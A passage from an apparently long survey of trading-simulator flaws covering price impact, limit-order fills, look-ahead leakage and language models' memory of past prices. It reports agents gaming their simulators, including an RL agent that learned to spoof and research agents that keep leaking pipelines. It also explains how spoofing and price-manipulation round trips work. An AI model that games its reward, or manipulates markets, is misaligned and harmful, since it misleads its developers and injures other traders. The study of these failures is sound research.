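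*Right Place, Right Time* (Olby, Bacalum et al., 2025) shows how easily an agent can improve its score without learning about impact. The researchers, who work for Simudyne, fitted the company's simulator to Hang Seng index futures on 11 September 2023, trained agents to sell 5,000 units over the day, and tested them on a simulation of 12 September. They ran each simulated day with and without the agent's orders to split the trading cost into impact and the price movement that would have happened anyway, which they call risk.

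| Strategy | Risk | Impact | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sales at regular intervals | −8.5 | 42.6 | 34.1 |
| Best agent trained on total cost | −28.8 | 48.5 | 19.8 |
| Same design trained on impact alone | −2.7 | 30.9 | 28.2 |

The agent trained on total cost cut it by more than 40%, but had a higher impact than the regular schedule. All of the savings came from selling when the price was favorable anyway. Olby and colleagues suggest that reducing risk was a "shortcut" because it is easier than reducing impact. The agent was trained on one day and tested on one other, so it is unclear whether those were good times to sell in general or only on those two days. Agents trained on impact alone did reduce it, mostly by selling when the market was busy after lunch.

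A fourth approach is to learn the simulated traders from data. In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* (AAAI 2026), Zhang and Yu trained ten artificial traders on different rising and falling periods of a NASDAQ-100 fund. A neural network turned their combined actions into the next price change. The learning agent then traded in this market, paying a fee of 0.5%, and its orders joined those of the artificial traders. Over 12 test periods of real prices, the agent returned 2.0% on average, compared with 1.0% for buying and holding the fund. Its largest loss from a peak averaged 5.0%, compared with 9.1% for buying and holding.

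In falling markets, the agent lost 6.6% while the fund lost 14.2%, and in rising markets, it gained 12.2% while the fund gained 18.6%. Much of this resembles keeping part of an account in cash. Keeping about 45% in cash would have reduced the average peak loss by the same amount, though the agent earned somewhat more than that would have.

The test does not show that the simulated response to trades was accurate. The network learned to reproduce past prices, which do not show what an additional order would have done. The final test used recorded prices, which do not respond to the agent.

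All four simulators remove the crudest error by making large orders move the price. An agent could still exploit the simulated reactions, as described earlier. None of the four studies ran the stronger test of training an agent in one reactive simulator and scoring it in another built on different assumptions.

### Round trips that make money without a forecast

A badly designed impact model can be worse than none, because it may let an agent profit simply by moving the price. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) studies a trader who has no information about future prices but knows exactly how trades affect them. It defines a price manipulation as a series of trades that begins and ends with the same holding and has a positive expected profit. Huberman and Stanzl proved that when impact is permanent and follows the same rule at all times, only linear impact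 reliably rules out price manipulation. If there is also temporary impact, it can be nonlinear, but the permanent impact must still be linear.

If permanent price impact follows a square root, a trader can profit by buying shares one at a time and selling them all at once. Suppose a stock starts at $100, each trade permanently moves the price by a dollar amount equal to the square root of the number of shares traded, and the trader pays or receives the price after the move. Buying nine shares one at a time costs $101, $102 and so on up to $109, for a total of $945. Selling all nine at once lowers the price by only $3, to $106, and brings in $954. The trader makes $9 without any forecast and can repeat the trades. With linear impact of $1 per share, the sale would push the price back to $100 and the trader would lose $45.

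The agent in the price-manipulation experiment described earlier learned this pattern. A developer could create the same opportunity by accident. The square-root law describes the total effect of a large order, which a trader normally splits into many small trades. A simulator that applies the law separately to each small trade, and makes each price movement permanent, lets an agent profit by buying slowly and selling fast.

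Letting the impact fade does not necessarily solve the problem. *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact* (Gatheral, 2010) analyzes a model in which each trade moves the price by some function of the trading rate and the movement then decays. It shows that exponential decay, in which the remaining impact shrinks by a constant percentage per unit of time, excludes manipulation only if impact is linear. The slides for *Price manipulation in models of the order book* (Gatheral, 2009) give an example with square-root impact. The trader buys at a rate of 0.2 for five sixths of the period and sells at a rate of 1 for the last sixth. In the model's units, impact adds 0.0240 to the cost of buying and 0.0131 to the cost of selling. But the purchases leave the price higher when the sale begins, which earns the trader 0.0388, so the round trip makes a profit of 0.0017.

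Impact can also decay more slowly, as a power of time. If impact grows with the trading rate to the power δ and fades with time to the power −γ, the model can exclude manipulation only if γ + δ is at least 1. Gatheral cites empirical estimates of about 0.6 for δ and 0.4 for γ, which add up to 1. A developer who used the same γ but estimated δ as 0.55 from slightly different data would build a simulator in which some round trip is profitable. Satisfying the inequality may not be enough, because *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) cites later work that found inconsistencies in models that met Gatheral's conditions.

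Other models combine nonlinear impact with exponential recovery and still exclude manipulation. They apply the nonlinear function to the trader's accumulated volume instead of to each trade. In the nine-share example, the price would be $100 plus the square root of the trader's net purchases. Buying one share at a time would cost about $919, and selling all nine at once would return the price to $100 and bring in $900, a loss of about $19. In code, the two versions differ only in whether the program takes the square root before or after adding up the trades.

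Gatheral notes that if manipulation is possible, no optimal strategy exists, since the trader can always do more of it. A learning agent's simulated profit then grows until the agent reaches a limit on its position or its number of trades. Developers can check whether a market model allows manipulation before they train an agent on it. For example, *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact*, a 2025 paper on dealers who trade shares to offset the risk of their options, proves that its model allows no profitable round trips in the underlying asset. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) excludes profitable round trips when costs are calculated from the logarithm of the price, but not when they are calculated in money, as they are in a trading agent's account.

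A profitable round trip in a simulator is usually evidence of an error. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014) calls a machine that mechanically pumps money out of real markets "highly implausible", but acknowledges that nobody has proved it impossible. Some real markets may allow profitable round trips. *Optimal attacks* shows that a market can satisfy Huberman and Stanzl's condition and still permit them if price movements force other investors to trade. A trader could push the price to the level at which the others must buy, and sell to them.

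### An agent that learned to spoof

Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can fill them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. It is illegal in the United States. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to spoof. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether an agent rewarded only for profit would learn to spoof unprompted.

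Byrd simulated a market in ABIDES with 500 traders who placed random orders around a private estimate of the stock's value, 500 who traded whenever the price differed from their estimate, and ten fast traders who predicted price movements from the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. The learning agent earned the profit on each completed sale, minus a small charge for every request it sent to the exchange. One version, which could only buy at the current price, sell or do nothing, earned an average of $405 a day. Another version could also place bids below the market price, move them and cancel them. With bids for 2,500 shares, it earned $61,764 a day, about 150 times as much as the first version. With bids for 1,500 shares, it earned $120,997 a day.

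The second agent bought shares and then placed large bids just below the best price. The fast traders took these bids as a sign of demand and pushed the price up. The agent then sold its shares and canceled the bids. Byrd had trained a neural network to recognize spoofing from sequences of 20 actions by a scripted spoofer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network's average score was 0.76 for the second agent and practically zero for the restricted one.

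Part of the agent's profit comes from a simulator error. With bids for 2,500 shares, nine of the ten fast traders lost an average of about $757,000 a day each but never changed their rule, whereas a real trading firm would notice and stop. Most of the money they lost went to the other thousand traders, and the agent's profit was less than 1% of the total.

Spoofing also works in real markets, so the strategy is not an error. Byrd cites evidence of widespread spoofing on the Korea Exchange and a survey of research that found it profitable. In 2020, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed and settled 16 spoofing cases, one of them for $920 million. A more accurate simulator would probably reduce the agent's profit, but its simulated traders would still have to respond to orders in the book, as real traders do, and some could be misled. Comparing simulated profit with real profit therefore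 cannot identify this behavior as a fault. A developer has to exclude it directly, by restricting the agent's actions or penalizing manipulation.

The law may not settle the question either, because the US definition of spoofing depends on intent. Byrd suggests that under the guidance in force in 2022, an agent's spoofing might not have counted as a violation if its developer never intended it.

Byrd tried two ways of using the spoofing detector during training. One reduced the reward for a profitable sale when the preceding actions looked like spoofing, and the other made suspicious actions less likely. The detector scores fell to 0.07 and 0.04, and the agents still earned about $20,000 and $22,000 a day. Byrd concludes that they stayed profitable without learning to spoof. But most of the fast traders still lost about $85,000 a day each, compared with less than $2,000 when the agent could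 not place or cancel bids. The agents may have misled the fast traders in ways the detector did not recognize.

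## Orders filled more easily than in a real market

A simulator can charge the right cost for every trade and still overstate profit if it fills limit orders that a real market would have left unfilled. This error matters most for market makers, who trade mainly with limit orders, but it affects any agent that tries to save the spread by waiting for a better price.

### How a waiting order fills

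Suppose the best bid for a share is $10.00, the best ask is $10.01, and other buyers have already bid for 5,000 shares at $10.00. A trader who bids for 100 shares at that price joins the back of the queue. Incoming sales fill the oldest bids first, so the trader has to wait for the 5,000 shares ahead to clear. If incoming sales fill 3,000 of those shares and buyers cancel bids for another 1,500, 500 remain ahead. A sale of 550 shares then fills half of the trader's order. Cancellations behind the order don't change its place. If the price rises first, the order stays unfilled, and the trader must either keep waiting or join the back of a new queue at a higher price.

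Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, used real money to measure how often limit orders fill. For a week in February 2024, they kept the smallest allowed order at both the best bid and the best ask for a bitcoin future on the Binance exchange, and canceled an order only when the price moved away from it. Of 232,897 orders, 127,051 (55%) filled. The rate was as low as 30% for orders that joined a long queue facing a short one, and above 90% for orders that joined a very short queue facing a very long one. But a short queue of bids facing a long queue of asks is also a sign that the price is about to fall, so the bids most likely to fill are often those that fill just before the price drops.

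### Adverse fills

Before the price can fall below $10.00, every bid at $10.00 has to fill or be withdrawn. If the price rises instead, only the bids that reached the front of the queue in time will have filled. So a waiting buyer buys before nearly every fall but only some rises. A fill just before the price moves against the trader is called an adverse fill.

Suppose a market maker bids for 100 shares at $10.00, and the simulator fills the bid at random moments, regardless of where the price goes next. The next price change is one cent, and is equally likely to be up or down. If the price rises, the mid price becomes $10.015 and the market maker gains 1.5 cents a share; if it falls, the mid price becomes $9.995 and the market maker loses 0.5 cents a share. The average gain is 0.5 cents a share, which is half the spread, so 1,000 fills earn $500.

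Suppose that in the real market 80% of the fills come before a price fall. The average result is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1 cents a share, and 1,000 fills lose $100. Before fees, the market maker breaks even if 75% of the fills come before a fall.

DeLise (2024), in *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill*, derives the average price movement from a simple model. In each second, the price rises by one tick with probability u, falls by one tick with probability d, or stays the same. A bid always fills if the price falls, and otherwise fills with probability r. In the second of a fill, the price moves on average by

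(ru − d) / (d + r(1 − d)) ticks

This is negative whenever rises and falls are equally likely and r is less than 1. For futures on 10-year US Treasury notes, DeLise estimated u and d at 0.0173 and r at 0.018, which gives about −0.48 ticks, close to the measured average of −0.45. Half the spread in this market is usually 0.5 ticks, so the price movement cancels nearly everything the market maker earns from the spread.

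DeLise's simulated orders ran against live prices on Trading Technologies, a professional platform whose simulator gives each order an imaginary place in the real queue. Albers and colleagues found the same effect with real orders. On average, the price moved about 0.8 basis points against their orders within five seconds, more than the rebate of 0.5 basis points that the exchange pays its most favored traders for limit orders. From the same data, they selected the orders that a simple market maker would have placed, quoting on both sides and then, once it held a position, only on the side that would close it. A round trip most often made a small gain, but larger losses outweighed these gains, and the strategy lost almost 60% in just over three days.

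### What each shortcut rewards

The simplest fill rule executes an entire limit order as soon as the price touches its limit. If an agent has a bid at $10.00 and the price dips to $10.00, a few hundred shares trade and the price rises again, the simulated agent has bought at the lowest price of the day. In a real market, the order would not have filled if thousands of shares were still ahead of it in the queue. Touch fills reward placing bids where falls tend to stop, but a real order is most likely to miss these profitable trades.

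Another shortcut puts the agent at the front of the queue, so the next sale always fills its bid. This rewards canceling and replacing orders at every step, because the agent never loses its place. It also makes weak forecasts look valuable. Prices often rise after the queue of bids grows long and the queue of asks grows short, but in a real market the agent's bid would be at the back of the long queue when the rise came. Albers and colleagues found that bidding on this signal, and selling on the opposite one, lost about 0.47 basis points per round trip even with the rebate.

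A simulator that does model the queue usually needs an assumption about which orders other traders cancel. *Simulating and analyzing order book data* (2013) assumes that all orders in the queue except the agent's are equally likely to be cancelled. Lu and Abergel (2018), in *Order-book modelling and market making strategies*, make cancellations more likely near the back, where they are less likely to move the agent's order forward. If they are right, a simulator that uses equal probabilities moves the agent's order forward too quickly and rewards the agent for joining long queues.

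A simulator that fills a whole order at once rewards agents for placing large orders. Lalor and Swishchuk (2026), in *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection*, report that on one day in April 2024 the average trade in S&P 500 futures was for 3.47 contracts. Even at the front of the queue, an order for 100 contracts would need about 29 trades of that size to fill, and the price could move away before then.

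In a simulator without delays, an agent can cancel its bid as soon as its data suggest the price will fall. In a real market, the bid may be filled before the cancellation reaches the exchange. Instant cancellation therefore rewards the agent for quoting until the last moment and avoiding adverse fills that a real trader would suffer.

DeLise tested three fill rules on one day of recorded Treasury futures prices, using a strategy that always quoted at the best bid and ask, and compared them with the live simulator:

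| Fill rule | Orders | Fills |
|---|---|---|
| Every market order fills the agent's order | 13,935 | 11,859 |
| Fills after random waiting times | 3,785 | 1,134 |
| Certain fill if the price moves through the order, otherwise a small chance | 3,459 | 2,259 |
| Live simulator | 3,305 | 1,985 |

The first rule produced a profit on a completely different scale from the live simulator's. The second had little more than half as many fills as the live simulator but still made a good profit, because it left out the fills that adverse price movements cause. Reducing the number of fills does not correct their timing. The third rule came closest to the live result, although DeLise had set its fill rate using data from that same day.

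The market model can also change which strategy looks best. In one of Lu and Abergel's models, every order has the same size, so queues rarely empty suddenly and a market maker's best policy is to quote all the time. Once they added realistic order sizes, including large trades that clear a whole queue, the best policy was to stay out of the market most of the time and quote mainly when both queues were long and balanced. When they replayed about four and a half months of Eurostoxx 50 futures data, quoting all the time lost €26,890 a day, and the selective policy earned €540.

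### When a daily bar hides the order of events

Many backtests have no order book, only daily bars that record the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices. The bars don't record whether the high or the low came first, which can change an agent's profit. Suppose a share opens at $100, reaches a high of $106 and a low of $97, and closes at $101. An agent has a limit order to buy at $98 and plans to sell at $105. If the low came first, the agent bought at $98 and sold at $105, for a gain of $7. If the high came first, it bought at $98 on the way down and still holds the share at the close, with a paper gain of $3.

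*Backtest of Trading Systems on Candle Charts* (Maier-Paape and Platen, 2014) works out which combinations of orders cause this problem. A limit order to buy is ambiguous only if it comes with a target price that the same bar reaches. For a share the agent already holds, a bar is ambiguous if it contains both the target and the stop-loss, the price at which the agent would sell to limit a loss. An agent that had bought at $100, with a target of $105 and a stop-loss at $98, could have gained $5 or lost $2 on the day above.

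When a bar reaches both the target and the stop-loss, the program can assume the worst case, assume the best case, ignore the trade or load more detailed prices. Maier-Paape and Platen complained that widely used software ignored the problem. A program that always assumes the best case rewards an agent for placing its target and stop-loss within a normal day's range, because any day that reaches both counts as a win. *Correctness of Backtest Engines* (Löw, Maier-Paape and Platen, 2015) describes how to check a program's decisions with a finite set of artificial bars. A program that passes still uses touch fills, because the method assumes that an order fills at its own price once the bar reaches it.

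### One market maker in two simulators

Lalor and Swishchuk counted adverse fills for a simple strategy in four US futures contracts, over one trading day each in April 2024. The strategy placed one-contract bids and asks a fixed distance apart and replaced them as they filled. A fill was adverse if the next change in the best price went against it. The table's last column shows the share of adverse fills in a simulator they built later.

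| Futures contract | Fills | Adverse fills | Share | Share in their stricter simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 941 | 767 | 82% | 73% |
| Nasdaq 100 | 1,929 | 1,269 | 66% | 85% |
| Crude oil | 625 | 518 | 83% | 83% |
| 10-year Treasury notes | 224 | 199 | 89% | 17% |

If fills were unrelated to the price, about half would be adverse by chance. The counts come from the Trading Technologies simulator, not from real trades. They also do not directly measure losses, because the bids and asks were up to 16 ticks apart.

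Lalor and Swishchuk then tested a different strategy in two simulators of their own. They calculated this strategy, an optimal-control rule, from equations describing the market instead of training an agent to learn it. Each second, the rule determines whether to post one contract at the best bid, the best ask or both, based on the time left, its holding and a short-term price forecast. Both simulators use recorded prices and add market orders at random times. In the benchmark simulator, which follows a well-known textbook, every market order fills the strategy's waiting order, but the waiting order does not fill when the price moves through it. In the stricter simulator, each market order fills the waiting order with a probability of 0.2, and the waiting order always fills when the price moves through it.

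The strategy did reasonably well in the benchmark and much worse in the stricter simulator over 330 paths of 120 seconds each in crude oil futures. The other three contracts gave similar results. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the fill rules, because Lalor and Swishchuk also recalculated the strategy for the lower fill probability. That probability, 0.2, is a heuristic based on the mix of fills in their first experiment. It reproduces the share of adverse fills in crude oil but fails badly for Treasury notes, where queues are much longer. Lalor and Swishchuk acknowledge that the probability should be much lower for Treasury notes and that the results for that contract are more inflated.

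### Market makers that learn

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Market-Making* (Lalor and Swishchuk, 2024) had already applied the same fill rules to a learning agent. The agent was trained on 1,000 episodes of artificial prices and tested on 200 more, once with adverse fills and once without. Most training episodes ended with a positive reward when there were no adverse fills, but with them rewards were largely negative in training and less negative in the test. The agent learned to keep its position to about one unit in either direction. Its only inputs were the price and its own holding, which gave it little basis for avoiding adverse fills. But it could have scored zero by never posting an order, so training had apparently not found even that policy.

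Lalor and Swishchuk tested each agent only under the fill rules it had trained with, so their results do not separate what the agent learned from how the simulator scored it. The same is true of the results for the two cost models described earlier.

Later simulators are more detailed. In *Resolving Latency and Inventory Risk in Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that earlier research on learned market makers assumed no delay and instant cancellation. Their simulator delays each order by a random 30 to 80 milliseconds and matches orders in batches every half second, as some exchanges do. The agent chooses how long each order will wait.

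In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, Moret and Lillo (2026) track the place of every order in the queue. When buyers and sellers were equally common, their agent earned more than a standard quoting formula at a similar level of risk. The formula began to lose money when about 58% of market orders came from one side, and the agent at about 60%. When one side dominated for long periods, the agent built up a large position and lost heavily. A second agent, trained on such periods and given an estimate of the current imbalance, made money on average before fees and the cost of closing the final position.

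Simulating the queue exactly is not enough to make fills realistic, because adverse fills also depend on how other traders behave. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) vary that behavior by training agents among traders who act at random, traders who respond to the current balance of orders, and traders who follow recent trends in that balance.

### Fill rules that are too strict

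To be conservative, a developer could put every order at the back of the queue, but this would reject some strategies that work. Albers and colleagues looked at orders that filled when their own queue was long and the opposite one was short. In the next second, the price moved against orders from the first tenth of the queue by an average of 0.06 basis points, and against those from the last quarter by 0.78. With the rebate of 0.5 basis points, the first group gained 0.44 and the second lost 0.28, before the cost of closing the position. A trader fast enough to reach the front therefore has an advantage that this simulator would leave out, and an agent trained in it might learn to stop quoting.

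A fill rule can undercount fills and still make them look better than they would be in a real market. *Optimal order placement in limit order markets* (2012) fills a bid only if sales over the next minute exceed the whole queue ahead of it. This is conservative because it ignores cancellations, but it also leaves out bids that fill when the price falls through them, which are bad fills for the buyer.

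Comparing the simulator with real orders is more reliable than choosing a strict or lenient rule for filling orders in advance. When a trade clears a whole price level, Lu and Abergel's replay fills the agent's order even if it was last in the queue. Comparisons with actual trading showed that this choice could change a strategy's turnover by up to 20%, and that leaving out such fills overstated its results. The fill probability may be fairly easy to estimate, since Albers and colleagues explained about 95% of the variation in their fill rates using only the sizes of the two queues. A developer would also have to match how prices move after a fill, and small test orders give less information about how prices move after large orders are filled.

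A developer who has no real orders to compare with the simulated ones can run the same strategy under a lenient and a strict fill rule, provided that both include adverse fills. If the strategy makes money only under the lenient rule, its profit depends on a queue position that the developer has not yet shown it can get.

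## Decisions that use information from the future

A simulator with accurate costs and realistic fills can still have look-ahead leakage, which lets an agent trade on facts that nobody had at the time. A simulated decision is free of leakage if every input was available when the agent decided and the price the agent paid came after the last input.

Splitting the data in time order does not guarantee either condition. A developer may train on data from 2010 to 2020 and test on data from 2021, but the split does not change what each row contains. If the row for 4 March 2021 contains an average that runs to 9 March, the agent still trades on the next week's prices. Leakage is a simulator error, so a fresh test period does not expose it, because the same program will build rows with the same fault from any recorded history.

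### How later information gets into the data

A moving average can let a trading rule use future prices. For example, a rule might buy a share at the close if the price is below its three-day average, and sell it at the next close. A trailing average covers today and the two days before, but a centered average, which is useful for smoothing charts, covers yesterday, today and tomorrow. With a centered average, the decision to buy depends partly on the price at which the share will be sold.

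| Day | Close | Trailing average | Profit | Centered average | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $100 | – | – | – | – |
| Tuesday | $102 | – | – | $100.67 | no trade |
| Wednesday | $100 | $100.67 | −$4 | $99.33 | no trade |
| Thursday | $96 | $99.33 | +$3 | $98.33 | +$3 |
| Friday | $99 | $98.33 | no trade | – | – |

The trailing version loses $1 and the centered version makes $3. The centered version skips Wednesday's trade because Thursday's fall pulls Wednesday's average below the price. If the share had closed at $91 on Friday, Thursday's centered average would have been $95.67. The centered version would then have skipped Thursday's trade too, while the trailing version would have lost $5 on it.

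Scaling prices can also leak future information. Suppose a share ranges from $10 to $110 over a decade, and a program rescales that range to run from 0 to 1. A price of $20 in the second year becomes 0.1. A rule that buys below 0.2 and sells above 0.8 will buy near the decade's low and sell near its high, although nobody in the second year knew where either would be.

Governments publish economic data such as monthly employment after the month has ended, and often revise them later. If a database files the final figure under the month itself, the agent gets the number too early and in a more accurate form than traders had. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) avoids this by using monthly snapshots of the US economy, built from an archive that preserves what was public on each date. Share prices adjusted for splits can also reveal information from the future. After a four-for-one split, data vendors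 divide the earlier prices by four, so a share that traded at $400 appears at $100. Companies tend to split their shares after large rises, so an unusually low adjusted price can hint at later success. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reverses these adjustments to recover the prices that traders saw.

A backtest that takes its shares from today's index has survivorship bias, because it omits companies that have since failed or dropped out. Suppose 100 shares lose half their value in a crisis, after which 80 regain their old price and 20 become worthless. Buying all 100 after the fall earns 60%. A backtest limited to the survivors shows 100%, and an agent trained on it learns that crashes always reverse. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a test called FINSABER, which covered 20 years and more than 100 shares without this bias. In that test, the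 advantages earlier studies had reported for language-model strategies largely disappeared. Those studies had used three to eight shares over a few months, so FINSABER's longer period and wider choice of shares may explain part of the difference.

Another error comes from daily bars, which put a day's opening, high, low and closing prices in the same row. If a program computes a signal from the whole row and then buys at the opening price, it uses information that wasn't available until later that day. For example, if a share opens at $100 and closes at $103, the rule "buy shares that rise today" makes $3 per share in the backtest without any skill.

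### An experiment that changes one rule at a time

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much several of these errors add to a backtest's results in *When Alpha Disappears*. In their clean protocol, the program computes its signals after the close and buys at the next day's open. Each day it ranks the shares by a model's forecast of their 5-day or 20-day returns, holds the top tenth in equal amounts, and pays 5 basis points on what it trades. They applied the protocol to 439 US shares from the S&P 500 and 186 Chinese shares from the CSI 300, testing each year from 2016 to 2024 separately.

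They then changed one rule at a time and kept everything else the same:

- Centered features: averages and similar statistics reach three days into the future.
- Same-day open: the program uses the whole daily bar but buys at that day's opening price.
- Whole-sample scaling: the program scales its inputs with averages and standard deviations from the full history, instead of the training data alone.
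- Future correlations: the program works out which shares move together from about six months on either side of the start of each month, instead of from the past year.
- Same-day close: the program buys at the same closing price that it used in the signal.

The experiment covered six kinds of model. Momentum ranks shares by their return over the last 20 days and involves no training. Ridge regression is a weighted sum of the inputs, with a penalty on large weights. LightGBM combines many decision trees. The other three are neural networks. The graph network also uses data on correlated shares, while the LSTM and the transformer process 60 days of data as a sequence. The table gives the US results for five-day forecasts. The second column is the clean Sharpe ratio, and the columns after it show how much each change added to it.

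| Model | Clean | Centered features | Same-day open | Whole-sample scaling | Future correlations | Same-day close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.49 | 0.00 | +5.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Ridge regression | 0.68 | +19.43 | +21.65 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| LightGBM | 0.57 | +20.11 | +22.83 | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Graph network | 0.33 | +18.83 | +21.06 | +0.04 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
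| LSTM | 0.25 | +4.67 | +4.26 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
| Transformer | −0.20 | +9.19 | +6.09 | +0.38 | +0.26 | +0.41 |

If daily returns are normally distributed, a Sharpe ratio of 0.68 means losing money on about 48% of days. With same-day-open execution, ridge regression's ratio was 22.33, which corresponds to losses on 8% of days. The Chinese results were similar. Ridge regression had a clean ratio of 0.84, centered features added 21.70, and same-day-open execution added 26.16. For ridge regression, both effects were positive in all nine years in both markets.

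Higher trading costs did not remove the false profit. At 50 basis points, ten times the standard charge, the clean US ratio for ridge regression fell to −2.43, but the ratios for both leaking versions stayed above 14. The leaks also raised the five-day ridge model's daily turnover from 75% of the portfolio to 117% with centered features and 170% with same-day-open execution.

### Why some leaks matter and others hardly do

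The two large leaks reveal the return the trade is about to earn. In the clean protocol, a position earns the price change from one open to the next, and a feature that reaches three days ahead covers that whole period. With same-day-open execution, the position earns the change from today's open to tomorrow's, and today's close reveals most of it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on the 2024 data by replacing each day's high, low, close and volume with values available at the open. The leaking US ridge model's Sharpe ratio fell by 35, while the clean model's changed only slightly.

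Whole-sample scaling reveals each input's average and standard deviation. The program applies the same two numbers to every share, so they barely affect how the shares rank. The result may not hold for an agent that trades one share on its scaled price, as in the $10 to $110 example. Future correlations reveal which shares will move together but not in which direction.

A program can't realistically buy at the close if it needs that closing price to decide, but its signal contains nothing that happened after the purchase. The error would matter more for a strategy whose forecasts lose their value overnight. The three weak leaks raised the US transformer's ratio by 0.26 to 0.41, but a neural network's results could easily vary that much between training runs.

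Zhang and colleagues did not reconstruct the list of index members for each past date, so survivorship bias may have raised even the clean ratios. Every version traded the same shares, so the bias affects the differences between versions less than the ratios themselves.

### When training makes a leak worse

The momentum rule cannot learn, so any leak it benefits from is the designer's mistake alone. Its score does not use the centered features, so they added nothing. Same-day-open execution added 5.41 to its Sharpe ratio because today's return is one of the 20 daily returns in the score. If daily returns are independent and equally variable, the correlation between one of them and the sum of 20 is 1/√20, or about 0.22. Even this partial information about the day's return was enough for a Sharpe ratio of almost 6.

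Ridge regression gained four times as much as momentum from the same mistake. The designer made the error, but training then made the model rely on it, because training gives large weights to inputs that predict returns well, and the leaked inputs predict them best. Part of the gap arose because ridge regression also had leaked inputs that momentum lacked, such as the day's volume. Training a reinforcement-learning agent to maximize simulated profit likewise rewards it for relying on a leaked input in its state.

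Developers can also introduce a leak unintentionally by keeping whatever backtests best. Of the six protocols, same-day-open execution gives the highest Sharpe ratio for US ridge regression, so a developer who selected on that ratio would choose it. A research agent that edits its own data pipeline and keeps whatever improves the backtest can make the same choice, which is why one experiment, covered later, plants a look-ahead strategy. Coding agents do something related when they recover later solutions to their tasks. A Sharpe ratio of 22 would make most developers suspicious, but a leak that affects only a few shares might raise the ratio from 0.7 to 1.5 and look like a real improvement.

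### Language models that remember what happened

Even with clean input data, a language model may remember what happened next from its training. In *Profit Mirage*, Li and colleagues found that the five agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower after GPT-4o's training cutoff.

They also tested the models' memory directly with 2,000 questions about market events from January 2022 to June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 averaged 85% on price questions, with full credit for an answer within 1% and half credit within 3%. They averaged 90% on questions about how a share moved over the following weeks.

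In another test, Li and colleagues altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing important news or replacing the price history with a random one. The agents made the same decision as before in 69% to 82% of cases. This is weaker evidence of memory, because an agent that usually recommends buying technology shares would often make the same decision whatever the inputs, and because the test covered only dates before the training cutoff.

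*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) added a comparison with Pitinf, a family of commercial "point-in-time" models which their developer built to have no knowledge of events after January 2020. Agents divided their money each month among Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla, from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. Buying and holding the five shares earned about 25% in each period. The table shows each trader's return minus the buy-and-hold return, in percentage points.

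| Trader | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Rule that buys recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Rule that buys recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

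The standard models did far worse in 2024, but so did random trading and the rule that buys recent losers, neither of which has any memory. A change in the market could therefore explain a fall of around ten points. The stable Pitinf results support the memory explanation. However, the smallest model earned almost exactly the buy-and-hold return in both periods, so it had no advantage to lose.

DeepSeek's training data may also have covered part of the second period, in which case its 2024 result may still be too high. Benhenda gives its cutoff as July 2024, and Qian and colleagues measured its knowledge as ending in the third quarter of that year.

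These models learned about the 2021 market by training to predict text, some of which describes past prices, though nobody trained them to profit from that market. Choosing a model by its backtest favors models that remember those prices. DeepSeek had the best result in 2021 but did worse than four of the other five models in 2024.

Further training can have the same effect. Li and colleagues trained two small open models on data for the 30 Dow Jones shares from 2020 to 2022. On the first half of 2022, which was part of the training data, accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data outside the training set, accuracy fell by about a fifth.

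### Telling a model to forget, or hiding the clues

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to answer as if the current date were in the past. Qian and colleagues tested this with 2,226 facts about US share prices, economic data and interest-rate decisions. For most questions, the model chose from four possible values and marked its answer as already known or not. The instruction reduced the share of answers that OpenAI's GPT-5 marked as already known from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy barely changed, falling from 76% to 75%. Guessing would give about 27%.

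Discarding the facts that a model marks as known does not work well either. GPT-5 still got 75% right among the facts from before its knowledge cutoff that it had marked as unknown, compared with 33% for facts from after the cutoff.

A developer can instead hide company names and dates, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a study in which models worked out both from small clues. Jia tested the effect of dates by giving 15 models monthly US economic data and asking for trading ideas. Jia measured how much more often each model predicted falling prices in crisis months than in calm years. For Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, adding only the date to anonymized data raised this gap by 19 percentage points. When Jia labeled the data with a date five and a half years off, the forecasts tended to follow the false date, with the largest effect, about 50 points, in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. All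 six models from 2026 responded to both the true and the false dates.

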